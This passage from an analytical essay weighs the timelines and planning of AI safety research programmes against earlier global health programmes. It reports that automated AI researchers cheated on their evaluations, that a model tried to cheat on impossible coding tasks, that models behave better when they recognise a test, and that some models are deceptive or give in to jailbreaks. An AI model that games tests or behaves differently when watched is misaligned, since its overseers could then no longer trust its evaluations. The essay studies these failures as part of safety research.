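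Dalrymple's forecast was wrong because he expected the rest of the world to move more slowly than it did, whereas Gates expected his own scientists to move faster than they did. Faster progress elsewhere also overtook some of the Grand Challenges projects. For example, drug companies cured hepatitis C with pills while Rafi Ahmed was studying exhausted immune cells.

#### Where the programme stands

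Ammann wrote that the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. The cybersecurity call, open from May to 1 July 2026, offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team building verified software and £2 million to £3 million to a team attacking it, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026). By mid-November ARIA had not yet announced the winners. It was also accepting further proposals on a rolling basis from teams that would work in eight-week cycles, with outside attackers testing each system.

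That leaves about thirteen months. Eight-week cycles suit a short programme, and software doesn't need clinical trials, but the winners will have to write the software, prove it secure and find somebody to use it.

ARIA deserves credit for changing course early. It stopped the machine learning work roughly a year and a half into the programme, before awarding the £18 million, whereas the Gates Foundation's large five-year grants had made quick changes difficult. But several teams had already spent months on proposals for funding that was no longer on offer, and the programme now depends on AI companies to supply abilities that it had once meant to develop in a secure non-profit. Ammann lists as an open question whether the most advanced models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. The proof checker protects against some of that risk, but a person still has to write a specification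 worth proving, probably with AI's help.

Changing the goal also makes the end date harder to interpret. If ARIA has good verified software at the end of 2027, it will have met the goal it set in 2026, but nobody will know whether its 2024 plan would have worked. Ammann intends to keep "regularly recalibrating" what counts as ambitious, which is reasonable while AI changes so quickly but makes it difficult to judge whether the programme is late.

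She did give evaluators a fixed standard to check, though. In the narrow sense, the programme succeeds if it produces credible demonstrations on systems that matter, and a toolkit that makes them possible, before it ends. She expects the most important applications to come from other people afterwards. To help them, ARIA makes the tools open source by default and is thinking about who will maintain them after 2027. In 2003, the Gates Foundation had made no comparable public statement about how much would happen during the grants and how much would come later.

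### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests powerful AI models, launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million. The project pays outside researchers to work on two questions from the institute's *Our priority research areas*: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, and how to design systems that don't try.

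Neither question has a date attached. The Grand Challenges board would probably have called both big problems, because neither names a single obstacle. The institute lists narrower topics under them, but it also welcomes other proposals relevant to the two questions. This mixes directed and investigator-led research, and it includes the kind of field-building that the board excluded in 2003.

The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. About 7 percent of applicants won a grant, compared with under 3 percent of the teams that wrote to the Grand Challenges. By then companies, charities and other governments had raised the fund to £27 million, of which OpenAI gave £5.6 million. Grants run from £50,000 to £1 million, and the 60 grants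 would average about £450,000 if they used the whole fund.

Many of the winners come from other fields and are applying those fields' methods. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, both economists, are using the theory of incentives and information to study questions about AI, such as what happens if developers build a system to forget some of what it has learned about a user. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, so that developers could better predict what sort of model it will produce. LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

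Kyle Myers found that scientists rarely move far from their earlier work unless they can expect a lot of money. These projects avoid that difficulty by letting economists use the skills they already have, as did the astrophysicist who proposed to repel mosquitoes with light. This probably makes the economists much cheaper to recruit.

#### Two late dates

The UK AI Security Institute has missed two dates, both for awarding funding. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025) gives 5 to 19 November 2025 as the target for telling applicants the result. The government announced the winners about three months later, on 20 February 2026, although applicants may have heard earlier. The Grand Challenges programme ran eight months late at the same stage.

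The second slip is more serious. In its press release that February, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the UK government promised a second round of grants in the summer of 2026. By August, the UK AI Security Institute had a notice on the fund's site, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme was unlikely to run in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. The institute gave no reason.

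Lack of money may soon no longer be the explanation. According to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, the government promised the institute another £120 million in October, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing. It isn't clear how much of this will go to outside researchers. A gap between funding rounds matters more to a small field than to a large one, because a researcher who has just moved into alignment may need a second grant to stay.

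#### Early results

Papers have begun to appear. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026) acknowledges funding from the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving. Alignment midtraining is an extra stage, between a model's general training and its final adjustments, in which developers train it on texts about how it should behave. The paper came out seven months after the institute announced its grants, so its authors may well have begun the work before the announcement, as Ahmed's group had with its most famous result. A few papers can't show whether the fund is working, but it would be unreasonable to expect more after less than a year.

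The project relies on its funders to put its results into use. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business all contribute, and the first two train advanced models themselves, so they have an interest in any method that works. The project also offers introductions to private investors. But the institute does not appear to have asked for anything like the global access plans that the Grand Challenges teams had to write, and nothing obliges the companies to use what they have helped to pay for.

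### Amodei's target for 2027

In an April 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a promise about *interpretability*, research that tries to explain a model's behaviour by studying what happens inside it. Gülen (2025), in *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, reported the goal as reliably detecting most problems in AI models by 2027. Amodei was very worried about releasing powerful models while people understood so little of how they work inside.

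Amodei chose the date because AI was advancing quickly. He argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that nobody can stop the technology from advancing, but that people can influence the order in which things are built. He wanted ways of inspecting models to be ready before the models became too powerful.

*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, cites Amodei for a much longer projection, that reliably understanding the insides of models could take five to ten years, or until 2030 to 2035 counting from 2025. The two aims are not identical, because a doctor can detect most tumours without understanding cancer. But the dates seem to differ because one is a deadline and the other a forecast. The paper sets the projection beside expert predictions that AI could match general human abilities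 as early as 2027, the same year as Anthropic's goal.

The goal is also hard to test. To know that a method detects most problems, researchers have to know how many there are. One way round this is to plant faults on purpose, as in the third step of OpenAI's plan. If researchers plant 20 faults and the method finds 18, it has caught 90 percent of them, but that result is little evidence of how well it finds the kinds of fault that nobody thought of planting.

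A method could also find "most" problems and still miss deception, in which a model hides its real aims. Deception may be rare, but it is what worries many safety researchers most.

Soon after Amodei's essay appeared, Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, responded in a personal capacity with a post titled *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*. He argued that interpretability does not offer a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, though he used to believe that it did. After publication, he corrected the post's framing because he had argued against a stronger claim than Amodei had explicitly made.

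Late in 2025 Nanda's team at DeepMind announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer models completely and would work instead on practical safety problems where it could measure whether its methods helped. This is the closest parallel in AI safety to Gates's 2010 admission, though Gates kept his aim and postponed the date by about ten years. Nanda's team had no public date to postpone, and chose a smaller aim.

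Specialists in the same field have lowered their expectations, which gives outsiders good reason to doubt Anthropic's ambitious date. Anthropic could still meet its target. The two companies' researchers may disagree, and a method that doesn't catch every deceptive model could still catch most ordinary faults.

"By 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends, so in late 2026 the target was between weeks and a little over a year away. Anthropic hasn't obviously withdrawn the target, and no public test appears to have shown that the company has met it.

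### Missed, abandoned or not yet due

The table compares the four. A forecast here means an estimate of when the research will probably succeed, or how likely it is to succeed, so a target alone doesn't count.

| Programme | Money | Date set | Forecast published? | Interim milestones? | Plan for adoption? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment (OpenAI) | A fifth of the computing power secured by July 2023; never allocated, according to Fortune's sources | Mid-2027 | No | No; roadmap promised for later | In outline: share results and help other developers | Abandoned in May 2024 |
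| Safeguarded AI (ARIA) | £59 million | End of 2027 | No | Yes: a stop-or-continue decision after 12 months for software projects | Yes: early work with users, open-source tools, real-world demonstrations | Running with a new goal; date not reached |
| Alignment Project (UK AI Security Institute) | £27 million | None for the research | No | None known for the programme | In outline: AI companies among the funders, links to investors | Running; second round of grants missed its date |
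| Interpretability target (Anthropic) | Not known | 2027 | Only for a related aim: 5 to 10 years to understand models' insides | None known | None known, though Anthropic can use the results itself | Date not reached |

On this record, none of the four programmes has yet missed a date for its research. This is only weak evidence of good planning, because the Alignment Project has no target date and the targets for Safeguarded AI and Anthropic fall in 2027.

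OpenAI's team no longer exists, so it can't miss its date either. Counting only missed deadlines leaves out programmes that ended early and makes the field look more punctual than it is. Project HINDSIGHT was similarly incomplete, because it traced only the research behind weapons that the military had finished. A fairer record would include every goal from the day it was announced and list abandoned goals alongside late ones.

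None of the four programmes published a probability of success, and Gates apparently didn't publish his 20 percent estimate until nine years after the first grants. OpenAI came closest when it wrote that it was optimistic but not guaranteed to succeed, which a reader could take to mean anything from 20 to 80 percent.

There will therefore be no verdict on Superalignment in mid-2027. ARIA's programme should be possible to judge at the end of that year, by whether its verified software has survived the attackers and whether anyone outside the programme has started to use it. Anthropic's target will be harder to judge unless the company lists the faults it planted and reports the share its methods found.

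## Do the causes of delay apply to AI safety, and how should such a programme set its dates?

The health projects lost time to scientific surprises, translating research into practice, dependence on an existing system, and consent and politics. Each of these has a counterpart in AI safety, though some of the delays are much shorter there because nobody has to breed mosquitoes or follow patients for years. But a malaria researcher can count how many people fall ill, while an AI safety researcher often has no comparable way to tell whether a method has worked.

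### Surprises cost less, but the subject keeps changing

One badly timed enzyme delayed Austin Burt's gene drive team by about six years. A researcher who tries a new training method on a small AI model can often see within an hour that it doesn't work, and try another the same afternoon. Surprises are probably as common in AI research as in biology, but each one causes a much shorter delay.

The malaria mosquito that Burt studied changed little between 2005 and 2018, whereas AI companies replace their leading models every few months. A safety method that takes three years to develop has to work on a model that did not exist when the project began. Progress elsewhere can also make a project pointless before it ends. ARIA cancelled the machine learning part of Safeguarded AI because it judged that this had happened.

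### Translation without patients

In Scott O'Neill's dengue project, putting the results into use has taken longer than the science. By contrast, a new way of training a language model needs no clinical trial or factory, and generally no regulator's permission. Once a company trains a model this way, everyone who uses that model benefits. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, so a safety researcher has far fewer people to persuade than a vaccine developer who needs the support of health ministries in dozens of countries.

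The method still has to work outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment from April in which it did not work there. The company gave nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 the task of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher, which stands in for people trying to supervise an AI smarter than they are. A score of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it possibly could. Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. After five more days and about $18,000 of computing, the copies of Claude reached 0.97.

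Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, two subjects it had not been tuned for. When Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its own production system, it found no statistically significant improvement. The company thinks this may be because its scoring method was crude and it tested only one idea, but it also warns that the automated researchers tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they are given. Many vaccines that protect mice have failed in people for a similar reason, although Anthropic's test, unlike a vaccine trial, did not require volunteers.

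Passing a test on a large model doesn't complete translation either. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that how an AI behaves in use also depends on the software and instructions around it, and on the person using it. In one experiment, the same surrounding setup raised one model to the top score on a measure and made no difference to another model.

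### Methods that depend on something else

A heat-stable vaccine was of little use to a clinic that still had to keep eleven other vaccines cold. Fixing one fault in an AI model can have the same limitation. If developers stop a model from lying, but a user can still trick it into helping with a weapon, the developers still need all their existing filters and monitoring. The parallel is loose, because a model that lies less is an improvement, whatever its other faults.

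Access is a bigger obstacle. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) points out that interpretability methods require a deep understanding of a model's internal workings and knowledge of specialised software, so people rarely use them when something simpler is available. Companies also keep many of their most powerful models private, and these are the ones that worry safety researchers most. A university team with an Alignment Project grant could finish its work on time and still need a company's help to try it on those models.

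A method can also make a product worse. When OpenAI first trained its models to follow customers' instructions, their scores fell on some academic language tests, a loss it called the "alignment tax". OpenAI wrote in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that people are less likely to adopt a technique with this drawback. It reduced the loss by mixing some of the models' original training data back in.

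### Consent from a few managers

O'Neill needed householders to agree, and Burt's successors need governments to agree. An AI company can change its own model without asking anyone. This saves years of meetings, but it leaves the decision to managers who are competing with other companies. A safety method that delays a release needs someone inside the company who will accept the delay.

### What automated researchers can speed up

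The Gates Foundation had to attract scientists to a neglected field, and AI safety is also short of people. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report on the April experiment, that they have "far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them". Their co-author Jan Leike planned to build an automated researcher when he helped to lead OpenAI's Superalignment team.

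In August 2026 a second group gave the automated researchers something closer to a developer's ordinary safety work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, picked ten known faults. They included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals. They handled each fault separately:

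1. Four copies of Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature and wrote a shared survey.
2. Five more copies worked in parallel. Each picked a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result.
3. Another copy checked the code. It rejected any method that used test questions or copied the answers of a stronger model.
4. The automated researcher then trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip. A separate program scored the result, everyone could see it on a shared forum, and the cycle began again for up to 48 hours.

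The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that starts at 0.6 and reaches 0.9 has closed 75 percent of the gap to 1. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests of each fault with a geometric mean, so a zero on any test made the whole result zero. A method that closed 81 percent of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would average 54 percent, but it scored zero under this rule. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

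#### Results

The automated researchers improved the model on all ten faults, closing between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, according to Anthropic. The leading method for each fault also beat the untrained model on a test the automated researchers had never seen. Most of the gains held up in simulated conversations run by an auditing tool called Petri, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The automated researchers overtook the best human idea on all seven faults for which people had made proposals, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting them off with a human idea didn't help. They cost about $4 an hour in model use, against $150 for a person. The $4 excludes the graphics chips, whereas the April experiment, which counted training costs, came to $22 an hour.

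Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was unfair. The people had a single attempt, while the automated result was the best of about 150, so luck raised it. For deception, the size of the automated researchers' advantage depends heavily on the comparison used. They closed 85 percent of the gap on average across several runs, compared with an average of 20 percent for the human proposals, but their best method was only about 20 percent better than the best human one.

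The most ambitious test was on a much bigger model. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's safety training. With about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model. Anthropic's summary calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its usual procedure. The paper itself makes a smaller claim, that the repair used 100 to 1,000 times less data than published training methods for other models, and adds that the result covers only these ten faults. Sonnet 5 was also trying to raise its score on the same kind of audit used to judge it. And it is barely weaker than Opus 4.8 on the researchers' capability index (156 against 158), so this is little evidence that a weak AI could repair a much stronger one.

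#### Limits

The paper's title limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures, meaning those that already have a test. Anthropic's alignment blog has the same study under a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The cautious title is better supported, because nobody checked whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks, and three measures of ability can't rule out damage to other abilities.

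A monitor found 39 cases of cheating by the automated researchers among 1,601 methods (2.4 percent). In 26 of them, the researcher had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Others copied the format of the tests or disguised a forbidden plan, and none of those reached the top three. Chen and colleagues caught the cheating partly by reading the researchers' reasoning, so a model that hid its reasoning better would be harder to catch.

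The study shows that finding a fix for a fault can take two days once there is a good test for it. A funder setting dates would still need to allow as much time as before for noticing the fault, finding a way to measure it, and later working on a real product. Chen and colleagues expect progress on harder faults to slow, because some may appear only when an AI works for days on end, and every experiment then takes days too. They also worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, because capability is easier to measure.

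### No agreed test of success

Researchers in Yogyakarta tested their mosquitoes by releasing them and counting dengue cases. The equivalent test for a very capable AI would be to put it in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does. Since nobody can do that safely, researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the results show about what the more capable AI would do. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that people make that judgement badly and can't easily learn from their mistakes. In most sciences a failed experiment eventually exposes a wrong conclusion, but here a wrong conclusion could lead to the release of a dangerous system.

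Combining several tests helps less than it seems to. Suppose that each of three tests misses a dangerous model one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. If they all fail for the same reason, they will all miss it one time in ten, and a company that assumed independence would underestimate the risk a hundredfold. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written research to make this worse, because copies of one model share their blind spots and developers train them to produce work that human reviewers approve of. The paper cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible programming tasks.

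One shared reason for failure, that models can recognise when they are being tested, has already appeared. In its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report released with the model, Anthropic found that training had made the model more likely to state that it was in a test, and that models rarely misbehave when they do so. Researchers then suppressed the internal patterns linked to recognising tests. In some scenarios the model became more willing to go along with harmful requests, though never more so than Anthropic's earlier models. The model's good behaviour in tests therefore depended partly on recognising them.

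A year later, after the security incidents involving its models, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the behaviour it missed. This is sensible, but it means that a programme that promised in 2024 to pass all the standard tests by 2027 would have promised something different from what people now want.

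### How long safety methods have taken so far

AI safety is young, so few methods have gone from a first paper to everyday use. The best known is learning from human preferences. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked people which of two short examples of a program's behaviour they preferred, then trained the program to do more of what people liked. It learned Atari games and simulated robot movements with feedback on less than 1 percent of what it did.

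OpenAI applied the same idea to language models. Paid workers wrote sample answers and ranked the model's own, and the company trained the model using a program that predicted their rankings. Leike gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, the older model, GPT-3, might explain gravity and the Big Bang, because it was predicting how a web page would continue. InstructGPT, the newer model, wrote that people went to the Moon and took pictures. In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for developers who build on its models, and called this the first time its alignment research had reached a product. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT with human feedback, and released it on 30 November 2022 (announcement quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*).

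Interpretability offers a second case. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder* on a tiny one-layer language model. This tool separates a model's internal activity into features people can interpret. Nearly two years later, Anthropic used such a tool to study Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability to recognise when it was being tested, the first time the company had included interpretability in its pre-release evaluations.

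| Method | Count starts | Count ends | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences | Paper, June 2017 | Early version for some OpenAI customers, January 2021 | 3 years 7 months |
| | Paper, June 2017 | Default for developers, January 2022 | 4 years 7 months |
| | Paper, June 2017 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 5 years 5 months |
| Sparse autoencoders | Paper on a one-layer model, October 2023 | Audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Just under 2 years |
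| Automated alignment research | OpenAI's plan, July 2023 | Anthropic's experiment, April 2026 | 2 years 9 months, to a proof of concept only |

These lags are far shorter than the 17 years for medical treatments that held up. But the sample is biased, like the weapons in Project HINDSIGHT, because methods that nobody adopted have no end date, so they are left out. The two finished cases also went quickly for reasons that may not apply to others. The inventors worked for the companies that adopted their methods, and customers liked what human feedback did to the product. People preferred the answers of a small model trained with human feedback to those of a model more than 100 times its size. A method for catching rare deception would not have this kind of customer demand.

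Adoption doesn't prove that a method is useful, either. In *Pando* (2026), researchers trained language models to make decisions by a hidden rule, then tested whether an AI agent could predict those decisions from ten examples, with or without an interpretability method. When the model explained its rule honestly, questioning it worked at least as well as examining its internals. When it didn't, one group of methods raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders gave limited benefit. Anthropic used its tools for a different purpose, so *Pando* doesn't show that the audit was worthless. But a programme that counted the audit as a success in 2025 would have done so too early.

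### Too slow to promise, too late to wait

Long lags are a reason to start research early and avoid promising quick results, even though fast progress in AI is a reason to want those results soon. A funder can set an early deadline without misleading anyone, as long as it publishes a forecast beside the deadline and plans by the forecast.

The portfolio model used earlier for the 44 health projects shows the size of the gap. Suppose a funder starts 20 AI safety projects, each with a 20 percent chance of eventually producing something that gets used, and wants results in three years. As before, the lags are lognormal with a log standard deviation of 0.5. The portfolio should eventually produce four successes.

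| Median lag from grant to use | Expected in use after 3 years | Chance of none after 3 years | Expected in use after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3.2 | 3% | 3.9 |
| 4 years | 1.1 | 31% | 2.7 |
| 6 years | 0.3 | 72% | 1.4 |

Sparse autoencoders had a lag of about two years, and human feedback had one of between three and a half and five and a half years. If the typical lag were six years, the funder would need about 190 projects instead of 20 to expect 3.2 successes by the deadline. More money can fund more attempts, but the field may not have enough researchers for 190 good ones. Automated researchers could help most with that shortage.

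The funder can use the same figures to decide how to react if nothing is in use after three years. If the lag is two years, that result would multiply the odds that the portfolio was worthless by about 30, and she should probably stop. If the lag is six years, it would multiply them by only 1.4. She can't interpret the result unless she has decided beforehand which lag she expects.

#### Buying time

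Some people would rather postpone the deadline. Dario Amodei called for this in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. With a six-year lag, two extra years would raise the expected number of successes in the portfolio above from 0.3 to 1.4.

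A safety programme can't count on those years. President Trump said the same month that the United States would not slow down, and any company that slows down alone gives its rivals a lead. A slowdown might also delay the better automated researchers that could shorten the lag. The extra time would still help with work that automation can't speed up, such as agreeing on tests or watching how a model behaves over months of use.

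### Setting the dates

A programme should give separate dates for at least the first result, validation and adoption. The dengue project released mosquitoes into the wild in 2011, presented trial evidence to WHO's advisers in 2020, and may get a WHO recommendation in late 2027. Any of these dates could be an honest answer to "when will it work?" In AI safety, the first result might be a method that works on a small model, validation a successful test on a model of the size companies sell, and adoption the method's use in a release. Anthropic's April experiment got a first result in five days but failed at validation.

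Each date should be a range based on the lags of similar projects. Adding a margin to a single guess is not enough, because even the psychology students' worst-case dates were too early on average. In the 20-project example with a six-year median lag, there is an 80 percent chance that the *first* success arrives between about 2.3 and 6.3 years after the grants. A funder could publish that range along with the 72 percent chance of having no success by year three. Announcing such a figure would be uncomfortable, but it would have spared Gates much embarrassment.

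The case for paying in stages is more mixed. Stopping early let ARIA redirect £18 million, but O'Neill needed the freedom to switch methods, and a gate as slow as the first round of Grand Challenges would use up half of a three-year programme. So the gates should be quick and should test progress towards the goal without tying the team to the method it proposed. Quick gates are easier in AI than in biology when a 30-minute experiment can rule out a bad idea. For faults that appear only over days of work, a funder may have to accept slower gates.

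Someone who could adopt the result should take part from the beginning. Both finished AI cases fit the pattern that Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues found in medicine, where ideas with an author in industry reached clinical tests much faster. Superalignment shows that working in the same building is not enough, so a funder should ask the company for a specific written commitment, such as a promise to test, on one of its own large models, any method that passes an agreed standard, and to publish the results. A company might refuse, which would be useful to learn before making the grant.

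Finally, the funder and the researchers should agree on the evaluation before the work starts. Chen and colleagues did this well on a small scale, by fixing the description of each method before seeing its score and keeping one test hidden. When they let the automated researchers practise on a single test, the improvement didn't carry over to others, which is a good reason to use several. In a multi-year programme, tests also go out of date as models change or learn to recognise them. The agreement should therefore let a named independent judge replace a test for stated reasons, with the old results left on record, so that the programme can't change its standard whenever it is about to miss it.

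### How much can one health programme show?

All this draws on a single programme with one main funder and one timetable. Its 44 projects shared the same mistaken deadline, so they count as one case of bad planning, not 44. People also remember the programme because it was late. Programmes that met their dates would attract fewer studies, and this case can't show how common they are.

Most of the delays in global health came from immune systems, mosquitoes and refrigeration, none of which affect AI. A funder who put the 20-year lag from the health model into the AI example would expect about 0.0003 successes after three years and might conclude that nothing was worth funding. Yet training with human feedback reached customers in less than four years. The health record is therefore a poor guide to how long AI research will take, and the few measured lags in AI are a better one, despite their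 bias.

The objection is weaker against the warning about optimism, because the evidence for that warning extends beyond the Gates Foundation. Students, curriculum writers and weapons engineers have all made the same kind of mistake, in fields at least as different from each other as vaccines are from AI. The advice to look up how long similar work took therefore doesn't depend on Grand Challenges. The advice to stage grants depends much more on the health case, so a funder should be less confident in it.

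Past lags in AI safety may also be a poor guide to future ones. Lags could soon fall well below two to five years if automated researchers learn to handle problems that have no ready-made test, but validation could take longer than it ever has if models become better at recognising when they are being tested. A funder would learn more from a list of AI safety methods, including those nobody adopted, than from further histories of vaccines. Such a list, which doesn't seem to exist yet, would give the date each method was first published and the date people gave up on it, if they did.
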